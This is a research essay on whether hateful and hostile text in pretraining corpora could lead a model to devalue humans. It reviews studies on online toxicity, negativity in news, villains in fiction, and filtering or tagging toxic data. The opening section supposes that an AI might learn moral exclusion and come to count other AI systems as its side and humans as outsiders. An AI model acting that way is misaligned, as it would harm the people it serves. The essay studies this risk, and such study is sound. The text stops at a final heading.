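The hate-speech figures would be much less relevant to the risk of AI turning against humanity if models learned nothing about people in general from text expressing hatred of particular groups.

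Hatred of particular groups may spread to humanity as a whole because hateful texts about different targets have much in common. They name a group, give reasons it doesn't deserve ordinary consideration, and conclude that harming it is acceptable. Haslam describes an older theory of "moral exclusion", in which people treat others as outside the group to whom fairness applies. A model trained to predict such texts might learn one general pattern, "some people do not count", that works for any named group. This would be simpler than learning each hatred separately, and the pattern could apply to "humans" as easily as to "islanders".

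The election posts give this argument some support. Gerard and colleagues found that 7 of the 15 possible links between their six elements captured 97.8% of the predictive information in all 15, and that the core of the structure was the same on all three platforms. Hostile rhetoric is therefore regular enough for a model to learn a general pattern from it, but whether the model would then act on that pattern is a separate question.

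The loyalty that hateful text shows to its own group may do little to protect humans from an AI trained on it. Nationalists spare their own people, but an AI doesn't belong to any human nation. If it learned to defend its own side against dangerous outsiders, it might count other AI systems as its side and humans as the outsiders.

The opposing argument is that a model would learn hatred as a trait of certain speakers. Hateful texts contain many clues about who is writing, such as the forum, the slang and the writer's other opinions. A model predicts better if it uses those clues, because most writers don't express such hatred. It could predict how a racist would continue a sentence without applying the racist's views when writing as a nurse. Under the persona selection model that Marks and colleagues describe, the learned hatred would affect a chatbot mainly if its assistant character resembled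 such speakers.

This argument seems weaker for mechanistic dehumanization than for ordinary hate speech, which is usually easy to recognise as the work of a particular kind of person. Administrators, engineers and doctors may all write about people as units to be processed, and an assistant is likely to resemble competent professionals like these. A model might therefore be more likely to pick up indifference from respectable documents than hatred from racist forums.

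Both arguments are compatible with a model having a general pattern of exclusion. They differ on whether the pattern affects the model's behaviour when nothing in the context suggests a hateful speaker. Researchers could test this by adding hateful texts about an invented people to one model's training data and, to control for negativity, equally scathing texts about a brand of tractor to another's. They would then give both models ordinary tasks involving people whom the added texts never mentioned. They might ask for a plan to fill a reservoir and check whether it accounts for the families living in the valley.

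If the first model's output showed less concern for those families, that would support the idea of a reusable pattern, unless the difference appeared only after an opening in a hateful speaker's voice, which would support the idea of a speaker's trait.

A second version of the experiment would be a sharper test because it would vary who expresses the hatred. In one corpus, all the hateful texts would come from a recognisable type of extremist, while in another, gardeners, nurses and accountants would express the same opinions. If models learn hatred as a speaker's trait, it should spread much further in the second case, because the model could no longer tie it to one kind of person. If they learn it as a reusable pattern, it should spread in both cases.

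The researchers would also need to test concern for humanity as a whole, because a model might become colder toward unfamiliar nationalities while still preferring that humanity survive, as most nationalists do. Such a model would have learned to disregard outsiders, which would be bad for many people, without learning to see all humans as outsiders.

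## Whether the web makes people look more hostile than they are

If a model learned something general about people from web text, its only evidence would be the people who write online and how they behave there. This could make people seem more hostile than they are, either because they are ruder online than in person or because a few hostile people write far more than their share.

### Whether being online makes people ruder

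The psychologist Suler (2004), in *The Online Disinhibition Effect*, listed six features of online life that weaken people's restraint:

- Anonymity: people can separate what they post from the rest of their lives.
- Invisibility: nobody sees a frown or a shaking head, even if everyone knows who is writing.
- Delay: someone can post an insult and leave before anyone replies.
- Imagined companions: readers give the other person a voice and character in their own heads, so the exchange feels partly like talking to themselves.
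- Make-believe: life online can seem like a game whose rules stop at the screen.
- Weaker authority: dress and surroundings don't show who is important, so people worry less about disapproval.

Suler thought disinhibition could also make people kinder. Some confide in strangers or go out of their way to help them, so disinhibition by itself doesn't imply that the web is nastier than ordinary life. He also rejected the idea that people show their true selves online. In his view, if a man controls his temper at work but loses it on a forum, both behaviors equally reflect who he is.

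Suler based the theory of online disinhibition on observations of online communities rather than an experiment, as AURA Lab's *Online disinhibition effect* notes. Lapidot-Lefler and Barak (2012) tested three of the theory's conditions on 142 students in Israel in *Effects of anonymity, invisibility, and lack of eye-contact on toxic online disinhibition*. They expected anonymity to matter most, but only the lack of eye contact had a significant effect on hostile messages on its own. Anonymity mattered only in combination with eye contact. With about 18 students in each of the eight groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

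Other evidence on anonymity is mixed. In *Perceived COVID-19 stress and online aggression among Chinese first-year college students*, students who felt more anonymous reported more online aggression, though this is only a correlation. *Digital Social Norm Enforcement* examined comments on online petitions and found that anonymous commenters were very slightly less aggressive than people who gave their names. Perhaps people who sign petitions feel they are in the right and see no reason to hide their names.

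There is better evidence that circumstances can make ordinary people hostile. In *Anyone Can Become a Troll* (2017), Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues gave paid participants an easy or a very hard quiz, then asked them to comment on an article about the 2016 Democratic primaries. The first three comments below the article were either civil or abusive. After an easy quiz and civil comments, 35% of participants' posts counted as trolling, which included swearing and personal attacks. The share was 49% after the hard quiz alone, 47% after the abusive comments alone, and 68% after both.

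The team also analysed 16 million posts on CNN.com and found that a quarter of the posts flagged for abuse came from users with no earlier flagged post. Some of these must have been the first offences of people who went on to offend regularly. The experiment didn't compare online with face-to-face discussion, so failing a quiz and being among rude people might have the same effect in person.

### The same people, online and off

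Bor and Petersen (2021), in *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility*, did make that comparison, in eight studies with 8,434 Americans and Danes. Four of the studies were surveys that asked how often people had behaved badly in political discussions, for example by making comments others could take as a threat. The table gives the average answers on a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (several times a day), and how closely each person's two answers matched.

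| Survey | People | Hostility online | Hostility face to face | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, first | 1,515 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.89 |
| Denmark | 1,041 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| United States, second | 998 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| United States, third | 770 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.84 |

People reported no more hostility online than in person, and those who were hostile in one setting were usually hostile in the other. Some may have given matching answers just to seem consistent, so in two of the surveys Bor and Petersen varied which setting they asked about first and compared only the first answers. Reported hostility was still no higher online.

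Yet the respondents found online discussions less pleasant. Bor and Petersen think this is partly because an insult on a forum has a much larger audience than one at a dinner table. In Denmark, the score for witnessing attacks on strangers was 0.17 face to face and 0.38 online, while the score for being attacked oneself rose only from 0.11 to 0.15. The American scores rose much less, from 0.28 to 0.34 for attacks on strangers and from 0.20 to 0.22 for attacks on oneself.

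The link between online and offline hostility also holds outside rich Western countries. Bor, Marie and colleagues (2026), in *Social media users experience more political hostility*, surveyed 15,202 people in 30 countries. In every country, people who were hostile online were also hostile offline, and they tended to have a stronger drive for status. The survey relied on self-reports, but *Social media users tend to face more political hostility* (Dolan, 2026) describes a follow-up dice-game experiment which suggested that participants answered honestly. Records of actual behaviour also fit the pattern. PsyPost's *Politically engaged Redditors tend to be more toxic* reports that, among 6.3 million Reddit users, those active in partisan forums were also more toxic in non-political ones.

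Even if nobody behaves worse online, the text could still be more hostile than ordinary conversation. The surveys measured how often people were hostile in a month, not how many of their discussions were hostile. In the first American survey and the Danish one, people talked about politics less often online than in person. If they were hostile equally often in fewer discussions, a larger share of their online discussions was hostile, and a web crawl collects the discussions. (In the third American survey, people talked about equally often in both settings.)

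Peaceful people may also avoid political discussion online. Khan reports in *Does the Internet Make Us Hostile?*, a summary of the research, that they tended to do so in two of three samples. The effect on whom people encountered was modest. In the first American survey, the chance that a discussion partner had an above-average drive for status was 52% offline and 59% online.

### How few people write the hostile text

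Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, scored 18 months of English comments with Perspective. They called an account abusive if it had posted at least one comment scoring above 0.9 for severe toxicity. About 929,000 accounts, or 3.1% of the total, met this definition. These accounts wrote 33.3% of all comments on Reddit, but only about 2.5% of their comments were toxic. Toxic comments made up 0.8% of all comments.

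Most of the abuse came from busy, usually civil members. When the team sorted about half of the abusive accounts by behaviour, 71% were occasional abusers, who wrote about 71% of the toxic comments. Serial abusers made up 4.3% of the accounts and wrote only 3.1% of the toxic comments, because they posted little.

The method exaggerates how few people are responsible. The team counted a comment as toxic only if it came from an abusive account, because the classifier was unreliable on everyone else's comments. By definition, the 3.1% wrote all the toxic comments.

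People who comment more also have more chances to be labelled abusive, because one comment scoring above 0.9 is enough. The abusive accounts averaged about 600 comments each, and the others about 40. If every comment had a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring above 0.9, regardless of who wrote it, an account with 600 comments would have a 45% chance of being labelled abusive, and one with 40 comments a 4% chance. Kumar and colleagues found almost no correlation between posting a lot and toxic behaviour, and concluded that heavy use alone doesn't explain the abuse. Their finding doesn't remove the problem with judging an account by its single worst comment.

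Americans believe that far more people post toxic comments than actually do. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, ran three studies with 1,090 people in total. Most were asked to guess what Kumar and colleagues had found, and on average they guessed that over 40% of accounts had posted a severely toxic comment. A group asked to pick out the toxic comments from a sample did so accurately, so the overestimate didn't come from misunderstanding the definition.

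The size of the overestimate depends on the threshold. When Lee and colleagues lowered it from 0.9 to 0.5, the true share of accounts rose from 3.1% to 33.1%. The average guess was thirteen times too high at 0.9 but only about a quarter too high at 0.5.

In the first of the three studies, participants guessed that the abusive accounts wrote 38% of Reddit's comments, close to the true 33%. Lee and colleagues suggest that people estimate the amount of abusive text fairly well but overestimate how many people write it. The accuracy of the first guess may be partly luck, because the same participants also guessed that 38% of accounts were abusive, as if all accounts posted about equally.

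Milder rudeness is much more widespread. Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues examined about 500 million comments from eight platforms over 34 years in *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time* (2024). They counted a comment as toxic if Perspective scored it above 0.6. In most of their collections, less than 10% of comments were toxic. The share was 1% in Reddit discussions of science, 6% in Facebook news discussions, and 19% in news and politics discussions on Voat, a largely unmoderated site. It was 5–9% in discussions on Usenet, which predates the web, so recommendation algorithms can't fully explain online rudeness.

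Most active users in those collections had written at least one toxic comment, although only between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 were extremely toxic. This doesn't contradict the Reddit figures, because Avalle and colleagues used a lower toxicity threshold and looked at active users.

### Counting comments and counting people

In a hypothetical forum with 1,000 members and 10,000 comments, 30 frequent posters (3% of members) write 100 comments each, which together make up 30% of the total. The other 970 members write about seven comments each, none of them hostile. The table shows three measures of the forum's hostility as the number of hostile comments from frequent posters varies.

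| What we count | 3% of their comments are hostile | 10% are hostile | All are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members who have ever posted a hostile comment | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Comments that are hostile | 0.9% | 3% | 30% |
| Hostile share of each member's comments, averaged over members | 0.09% | 0.3% | 3% |

The last row is an average that counts quiet and talkative members equally. The share of hostile comments is always ten times this average, because frequent posters' share of the comments is ten times their share of the membership. In this sense, the text makes people look more hostile than they are.

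But the share of hostile comments can also be lower than the share of people who have ever posted one. Reddit resembles the first column, with 0.8% of comments toxic and 3.1% of accounts abusive at least once. Someone who mistook the share of toxic comments for the share of abusive accounts would underestimate how many Reddit users have been abusive.

A model trained on this forum would be influenced by members in proportion to how much they write, so a member with 100 comments would count far more than one with seven. A base model asked to write a typical comment should be hostile about as often as the comments are. Hostility averaged across members matters more if a model forms a view of what people are like and that view affects how it treats them. The example covers only discussion. Comment sections and forums make up about 8% of web text, by Wettig and colleagues' count.

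### What a model could infer about the writers

To learn that few writers are hostile, a model would have to connect comments by the same person, which it could do if usernames remain in the extracted text. Training would then reward learning this. In the last column of the table, 30% of all comments are hostile but only 3% of members' first comments are, so a model would predict a comment from an unfamiliar name more accurately if it put the chance of hostility at 3% rather than 30%.

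If a corpus drops commenters' names and stores each comment separately, it is hard to tell whether a hundred rants came from one person or many. A model could still use similarities in style, but short comments contain few of them.

A model also can't use usernames to learn about people who read but never post. It could learn about them only from other text, such as surveys or the Reddit study itself. It might then give the right percentage when asked, without changing anything else it does. Lee and colleagues found something similar in people. After participants were told the true figures, they felt better and saw less moral decline in their fellow citizens, but their cynicism and their trust in human nature didn't change.

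No published experiment seems to have tested whether language models make this inference. Researchers could train two models on identical comments, attributing a hundred rants to one username for the first model and to a hundred usernames for the second. They could then compare how much hostility each model predicts in a new member's first comment. If the second model predicts more, the first has learned something about how many people are hostile, not only how much hostile text there is.

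### What people never post, and what moderators delete

Moderation also hides some hostility from public text. Moderators removed more than one in five comments on CNN.com, according to Cheng and colleagues, so a later crawl captures a politer discussion than the one that took place. It is hard to say how much moderation changes the overall picture. Usenet was largely unmoderated but no more toxic than many modern platforms. Voat, also largely unmoderated, was highly toxic, but it may have attracted more hostile people.

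Many people also restrain themselves when they write under their own names or for an employer. A hotel manager who despises the guests still writes "We look forward to welcoming you." A man who bullies his family at home is unlikely to post what he says to them.

Web text leaves out kindness in the same way. A woman who sits up all night with a sick neighbour may never write about it, and crawlers can't reach most of the private messages in which people comfort each other. Public text also contains a lot of talk between strangers. In Bor and Petersen's surveys, strangers were the only group with whom people discussed politics more online than face to face. People are often kinder to friends and family than to strangers, though they can also be crueller.

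Nobody has measured how much kindness and how much cruelty go unposted, so it isn't clear which the web leaves out more of. Giving every commenter equal weight would correct for the few who post the most, but it would still count only comments that people were willing to make in public and that moderators didn't remove.

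## How conflict and villains in news and fiction should be counted

Journalists and novelists write about far more harm than most of their readers ever experience, so web text can also make people look worse than they are this way. But crime reporters and detective novelists usually bear no ill will toward anyone. Whether their writing should count as hostile depends on whether we measure the harm it describes, the views held by the people in it, or the writer's judgement of those people.

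### Why bad news gets written and read

Newspapers rarely report that nobody was hurt. Suppose a city of a million people has 20 murders a year, each committed by a different person, and its newspaper publishes 10,000 articles a year, including ten about each murder. Then 2% of the articles concern a murder, although only 0.002% of the residents committed one, so murder is overrepresented a thousandfold even if every article is accurate.

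Readers also encourage bad news by clicking slightly more often on negative headlines. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) used records from Upworthy, a website that tested several headlines for the same story on randomly chosen visitors. After filtering, the main analysis covered 12,448 of 22,743 experiments, with 53,699 headlines. In a headline of average length (15 words), each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative, so one more negative word would raise the average click rate of 1.39% to about 1.42%. The effect is small, but differences between stories can't explain it, because all the headlines in each experiment led to the same story.

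Positive words were still slightly more common in the headlines, at 2.83% of all words against 2.62% for negative ones. Neither figure is a good measure of attitudes. The word list counted "kind" as positive in "kind of important", and "raped" as negative in a headline written to make readers imagine being attacked at work and then silenced by their boss, even though that headline was sympathetic to the victim.

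People in many countries react more strongly to bad news. Soroka, Fournier and Nir (2019), in *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news*, ran an experiment in 17 countries on six continents. According to MinnPost's *Worldwide humans are more responsive to negative news study suggests* (2019), 1,156 volunteers watched seven BBC stories while sensors recorded their heart rate and skin conductance, a measure of arousal. On average, the negative stories produced higher skin conductance and more variable heart rates. But reactions varied widely between individuals, and the effect was not statistically significant in some countries' samples taken alone. These measurements can't be used to distinguish sympathy from morbid curiosity, so a strong reaction to news of an earthquake isn't evidence of ill will.

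*Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines* (Rozado, Hughes and Halberstadt, 2022) used two classifiers to analyze 23 million headlines that 47 American outlets published from 2000 to 2019. Average sentiment fell over that period. The share of headlines expressing anger rose by 104%, fear by 150% and sadness by 54%, while the share of neutral headlines fell by 30%. The trends were very similar in the 18 outlets whose headlines were available for the whole period.

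Individual labels were unreliable, especially for emotions. The emotion classifier matched the human label on 39% of test headlines, but human raters agreed with each other on only 36%. For sentiment, the classifier matched the human label on 75%, and raters agreed with each other on 80%. Each year has more than 300,000 headlines, so the averages can still reveal a trend.

A bigger problem in counting hostility is that "negative" covers both suffering and bad behaviour. Rozado and colleagues give the examples of a prime minister who is a victim of defamation and one who is selfish. Their results can't separate the two, and a journalist could write either headline without disliking anyone.

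Reddit users' links determined which pages went into WebText, GPT-2's training corpus. People tend to share bad news, as the title of *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* states. If Reddit users do the same, a corpus built from their links would contain a higher proportion of bad news than newspapers publish.

### Trouble in fiction

Stories need trouble, because without it there is little to tell. People may also remember trouble better. *‘A fiction author can do anything, we’re bound by the facts’*, a paper on storytelling in science communication, describes an experiment in which people passed stories along a chain. They recalled more from stories with negative events, and they made ambiguous events negative when retelling them.

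Reagan, Mitchell and colleagues (2016), in *The emotional arcs of stories are dominated by six basic shapes*, traced the emotional course of 1,327 books, mostly fiction, from the free online library Project Gutenberg. They moved a window of 10,000 words through each book and scored the words in it for pleasantness. Three statistical methods supported the same six shapes:

- rise ("rags to riches")
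- fall ("tragedy")
- fall, then rise ("man in a hole")
- rise, then fall ("Icarus")
- rise, fall, rise ("Cinderella")
- fall, rise, fall ("Oedipus")

Five of the six shapes include a fall, and the other starts at a low point. Readers seem to like the falls. The most popular shapes by download count were "Icarus", "Oedipus" and "man in a hole", according to *A Survey on Sentiment and Emotion Analysis for Computational Literary Studies* (2018).

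The shapes don't show who or what caused the trouble. A book's score might fall because of a shipwreck or a betrayal. Reagan and colleagues warn that an emotional arc gives no direct information about the plot or its intended meaning.

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, came closer to counting villains. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro label 23,191 scenes featuring characters such as Jean Valjean from *Les Misérables* and the cruel young king Joffrey Baratheon. The scenes contained 54,591 character portrayals:

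| Moral level | Share of portrayals |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 23.6% |
| Flawed but good | 46.3% |
| Egoists, who put their own interests first | 27.5% |
| Villains, who actively seek to harm others or cause chaos | 2.6% |

Although villains were rare, 47.3% of the scenes had a negative tone. The 2.6% amounts to about 1,400 villain portrayals, compared with about 11,000 negative scenes. Even if every villain appeared in a different negative scene, at least 87% of the negative scenes had no labelled villain. Their tone must come from other things, such as grief, danger, selfishness or quarrels between decent people, or from villains who were not among the labelled characters. The scenes aren't a random sample of fiction, because the team dropped those with too little context, but they show that negative tone can be a poor measure of malice.

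Violence is easier to count when writers label it themselves. *Trigger Warnings* (Wolska, Schröder and colleagues, 2022) studied fan fiction from Archive of Our Own, where violence was the most common type of trigger warning. Its classifiers predicted the violence warnings with F1 scores of 0.585 to 0.798, depending on the set-up. Such a warning shows that a story contains violence but doesn't show that the author approves of it. Researchers could run larger counts on the 49,207 annotated novels in *STONYBOOK* (Pethe, Kim and colleagues, 2023), but they would need new labels to find out how many of the novels condemn their villains.

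### How much of a corpus is news or fiction

The shares of news and fiction in open corpora depend heavily on who built the corpus and how they filtered it. Wettig and colleagues' "creative writing" format covers stories, novel chapters, poems and song lyrics. Soldaini and colleagues list books as a separate source in Dolma, and so does *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), whose experiments used a small custom mix of 60 billion tokens.

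| Text | News | Fiction or books |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned Common Crawl (Wettig and colleagues) | 9.0% | 1.9% creative writing |
| The same, after the FineWeb-Edu filter | 6.7% | 1.3% creative writing |
| The same, after the DCLM filter | 3.9% | 5.4% creative writing |
| Dolma (Soldaini and colleagues) | Not listed separately | 0.2% books |
| Custom mix (*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*) | 8.8% | 8.1% books |

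All the percentages are shares of tokens. The DCLM filter nearly triples the share of creative writing and cuts news by more than half, so a developer's choice of quality filter can unintentionally change how many fictional quarrels and murders are in a model's training data. These shares are unknown for Olmo 3 because Ettinger and colleagues list no separate source of books or news, and they sorted web pages by topic but not by format.

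Dolma has few books partly for legal reasons. Soldaini and colleagues left out Books3, a collection used to train the first LLaMA model, because it was the subject of copyright lawsuits. Public-domain books are also hard to add because their legal status varies between countries and many scans are poor, according to *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025). Companies that keep their training text private may use many more books than these open corpora contain.

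### What a text depicts and what it endorses

An invented passage shows three levels at which a text can contain cruelty:

> Corvin held the miller's boy under the water until the bubbles stopped. *(depicted)* "Vermin breed," he told his men. "Somebody has to thin them out." *(held by a character)* Ada laid a place at the table for her son every night until she died, and the valley never forgave the men who had watched from the bank. *(the text's judgement)*

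The passage depicts the murder of a child. Corvin believes that the villagers are vermin and that killing them is a chore someone has to do. The passage presents the murder as wrong, although the narrator never says so. Readers infer this from how much attention Ada's loss receives and from the fact that the valley's people refuse to forgive.

Now replace the last sentence with "The valley was quiet after that, and the harvest was the best in years." The murder and Corvin's opinion stay the same, but the text now seems to approve, or at least not to mind. The usual measures would probably handle the two versions like this:

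| Measure | Original ending | Changed ending |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment score | Negative | Less negative |
| Toxicity score | Flags Corvin's speech because of "vermin" | Flags the same speech |
| Reader judging endorsement | The text condemns the killing | The text accepts the killing |

The version that accepts the murder would get the higher sentiment score, because a quiet valley and a good harvest are pleasant. The score would also be unreliable on a passage this short. Scores based on word lists usually do worse than chance on single sentences, so Reagan and colleagues used 10,000-word windows.

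The toxicity score can't distinguish the two versions, since the sentence that changed contains nothing rude. It might also miss the murder, because the drowning is described without abusive words. If it does, a filter that deletes flagged sentences, like the one for Dolma's web pages, would remove Corvin's speech but keep the description of the murder.

A reader judging endorsement would get both versions right, but other texts are harder. In Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal*, the speaker calmly recommends eating the children of the poor, and the essay condemns exactly that kind of calm. A labeller who misses the irony would record the opposite of Swift's view. Straight news reports often pass no judgement at all. A report of a massacre may quote the killer's reasons without comment, and a labeller should record this as "no judgement" rather than approval. (Classifiers that mistake such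 reports for hate speech make a similar error.)

A fair count would report what characters believe separately from the stance of the work. Mendu and colleagues came close by separating pages that promote a harm from pages that discuss it. But their scheme doesn't record characters' beliefs, so it can't measure how often training text includes a villain's reasoning in a book that rejects it.

### What a model might learn from a condemned murder

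Some people would expect the passage about Corvin to teach a model that cruelty is wrong. To predict its original ending, the model has to have learned that a murdered child leaves a grieving mother and that neighbours blame the men who watched. Many novels, obituaries and court reports follow the same pattern. A model trained on them should learn to predict condemnation after cruelty, which it would not learn from a corpus with no murders.

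Others would expect the model to learn ways of being cruel. Predicting Corvin's speech requires learning how a man justifies killing children, and training rewards getting the details right. Ada's grief in the next sentence doesn't erase what the model has learned. Someone could later give a base model a page in Corvin's voice and get more of the same without Ada's grief.

Both could be right, because someone can know how a cruel man talks without tending to talk like him, as most crime novelists show. The important disagreement is about how a model behaves when nobody has asked for a villain. If the persona selection model is correct, an assistant resembles the narrator or the neighbours more than it resembles Corvin, and it would not normally use what it learned from him. The AI villains of science fiction may be an exception, since an assistant is also an AI. But the model might likewise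 learn condemnation only as something narrators do, and it could then write a moving ending for Ada while having no objection to cruelty itself.

The evidence is thin and indirect. Yi and colleagues asked finished assistants to play 800 characters, 200 from each of four moral levels, and had language models score how faithfully they did it. Average scores were 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The assistants often replaced subtle malice with plain aggression. This seems to count against the repertoire view, since a model that knows cruelty in detail should be able to play a villain convincingly.

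However, Yi and colleagues attribute the weakness to safety training, which might suppress an ability the base model still has. Their data give this explanation some support. Models played egoists almost as badly as villains, even though egoists were slightly more common than paragons in the labelled scenes. This suggests that the rarity of villains in stories isn't the only cause. But the labelled scenes may not match what the models read in training, and the study didn't check the explanation by testing the base models.

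In a more direct test, researchers could train one model on many stories that condemn the cruelty and another on the same stories with endings that accept it. If both models became equally good at writing Corvin's speeches, the endings would not have affected the repertoire. If only the second model then gave callous advice as an assistant, the condemnation would have affected the first model's behaviour.

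The distance between the crime and the condemnation may matter too. They are two sentences apart in the passage about Corvin, but can be hundreds of pages apart in a novel. The Project Gutenberg books in Dolma average about 107,000 tokens, which would fill 52 of the 2,048-token sequences used to train Wettig and colleagues' small test models. A murder in the third chapter of such a book and the killer's remorse in the last would never appear in the same sequence. Larger models usually train on longer sequences, and some, like Olmo 3, also train on long documents. A model could also learn from reviews and plot summaries that the killer suffered for the crime. But a model trained on a long novel in short pieces will see much of the cruelty without the condemnation.

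## Experiments that vary the amount of hostile text in training

Researchers can test whether the amount of hostile text matters by training several models on different amounts and comparing them. Few teams have done this, because each amount requires training another model from scratch. The largest models trained this way have 3 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind commercial chatbots.

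The teams mostly varied text that a classifier called toxic or unsafe, or posts from an abusive forum. They then measured how often the models wrote offensive text or complied with harmful requests. (*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied text about AI systems instead, which raises separate questions.)

### Filtering and tagging toxic text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4. They started from C4 without its "bad words" filter, scored every document for toxicity with Perspective, and removed those above a cut-off. For one model, they removed the least toxic documents instead.

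They tested each model by having it continue harmless openings from *RealToxicityPrompts*, 25 times per opening. The table gives the share of openings that led to at least one toxic continuation. The last two columns show how much better or worse each model was than the model trained on everything at recognising toxic text and answering questions, after further training on those tasks.

| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Openings with a toxic continuation | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
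|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (below 0.06) | 92.2% | 49.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| None | 100% | 41.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.9 | 94.9% | 40.3% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 85.8% | 34.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 75.8% | 30.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 60.8% | 19.8% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

Stricter filtering made the models' output less toxic, but it also made them worse at recognising toxicity and at answering unrelated questions. Longpre and colleagues note that the decline in question answering may come simply from having less text to train on.

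The filter removed much more than hostile text. Its 0.5 cut-off discarded about a quarter of the corpus, while only about 0.3% of web pages promote hatred or violence. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much of the improvement came from removing hostile text and how much from removing swearing, sex and crime reports.

The first row slightly supports people who stress that most web text is neutral or kind. Removing the least toxic documents raised the share of text scoring above 0.5 only from about 24% to 26%, yet toxic continuations became noticeably more common. The mildest text may therefore reduce toxic output more than its share of the corpus suggests. However, each setting seems to have had only one model, so chance could explain part of the difference.

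Filtering for quality had the opposite effect from filtering for toxicity. When Longpre and colleagues removed the 27% of C4 that looked least like Wikipedia, books and selected websites, their combined measure of toxic output rose by 11%. This fits the finding that hateful essays often survive quality filters. But removing the highest-quality text also raised toxic output, by 10%, so the survival of hateful essays can't fully explain the results.

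In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) kept the toxic text in the training data and labelled it. They trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on 3.32 billion tokens of text. A classifier scored each sentence for toxicity, and the team put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" in front of it. When they used the trained model, they gave it the "good" marker first.

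The tagged model's unprompted text had an average toxicity of 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained in the ordinary way. Both models trained on the same toxic sentences, so the amount of toxic text can't explain the thirteenfold difference. People who think overall proportions matter little would predict this result. The tagged model also did about as well as the ordinary one on standard language tests, while the model trained on filtered text lost some accuracy.

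Adding the markers only in the second half of training worked less well than using them throughout. Tagging also didn't remove the model's ability to be toxic. When another model searched for prompts that would provoke offensive replies, every model's replies kept getting more toxic over the ten rounds, although the tagged model's stayed much less toxic than the ordinary model's.

### Adding posts from 4chan

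Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added text much closer to real hostility. They trained Olmo-1B, an earlier Allen Institute model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous and largely unmoderated forum. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, which raised the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models for each share.

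They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic:

- They gave the model a written instruction to be respectful and unbiased.
- They trained it to imitate example answers (supervised finetuning).
- They followed this with direct preference optimization (DPO), one way of training a model to prefer the better of two answers.
- They "steered" it, which means changing its internal activity while it writes. The team found directions in that activity that separate toxic from harmless text, then pushed the activity toward the harmless side in 30 of the model's components.

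The table compares the models trained on data with 0% and 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is Perspective's score, from 0 to 100, for the models' continuations of 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen (statements about minority groups) and 3,000 from *RealToxicityPrompts*. Prediction loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text, so lower is better.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, 0% | ToxiGen, 10% | RealToxicityPrompts, 0% | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% | Loss, 0% | Loss, 10% |
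|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Written instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised finetuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

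The base model trained partly on 4chan text was more toxic than the one trained on C4 alone, but after every treatment it was less toxic. The difference was small after supervised finetuning and large after DPO, which barely changed the C4-only model.

### Why more toxic text might make toxicity easier to suppress

Li and colleagues think the 4chan text gave the model a clearer internal representation of toxicity. A model represents many more concepts than its internal activity has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. The team measures a concept's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other concept's direction. A value of 0 means the direction overlaps with no other, and 1 means it lies along the same line as another.

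Suppose the direction for toxicity has a cosine of 0.8 with the direction for informal speech. Pushing the model's activity one unit away from toxicity then also pushes it 0.8 units away from informal speech, which would spoil a lot of harmless text. If the cosine is 0.2, the side effect is a quarter as large, and the developer can push harder before the model gets worse.

The team tested the idea on a tiny model that had to represent twelve sequences in four dimensions. They made one group of sequences rare in the training text. As they gradually added more of it, the group's entanglement fell sharply toward the average for the others.

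The evidence from the larger models is more modest. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activity of each component to tell toxic statements from harmless ones. On average, the classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the model with none. The team puts more weight on the best components, which are the ones it steers, and the 4chan model had more components with highly accurate classifiers. The mechanism is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that it caused the lower toxicity after DPO.

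### The cost of steering and the turn above 10%

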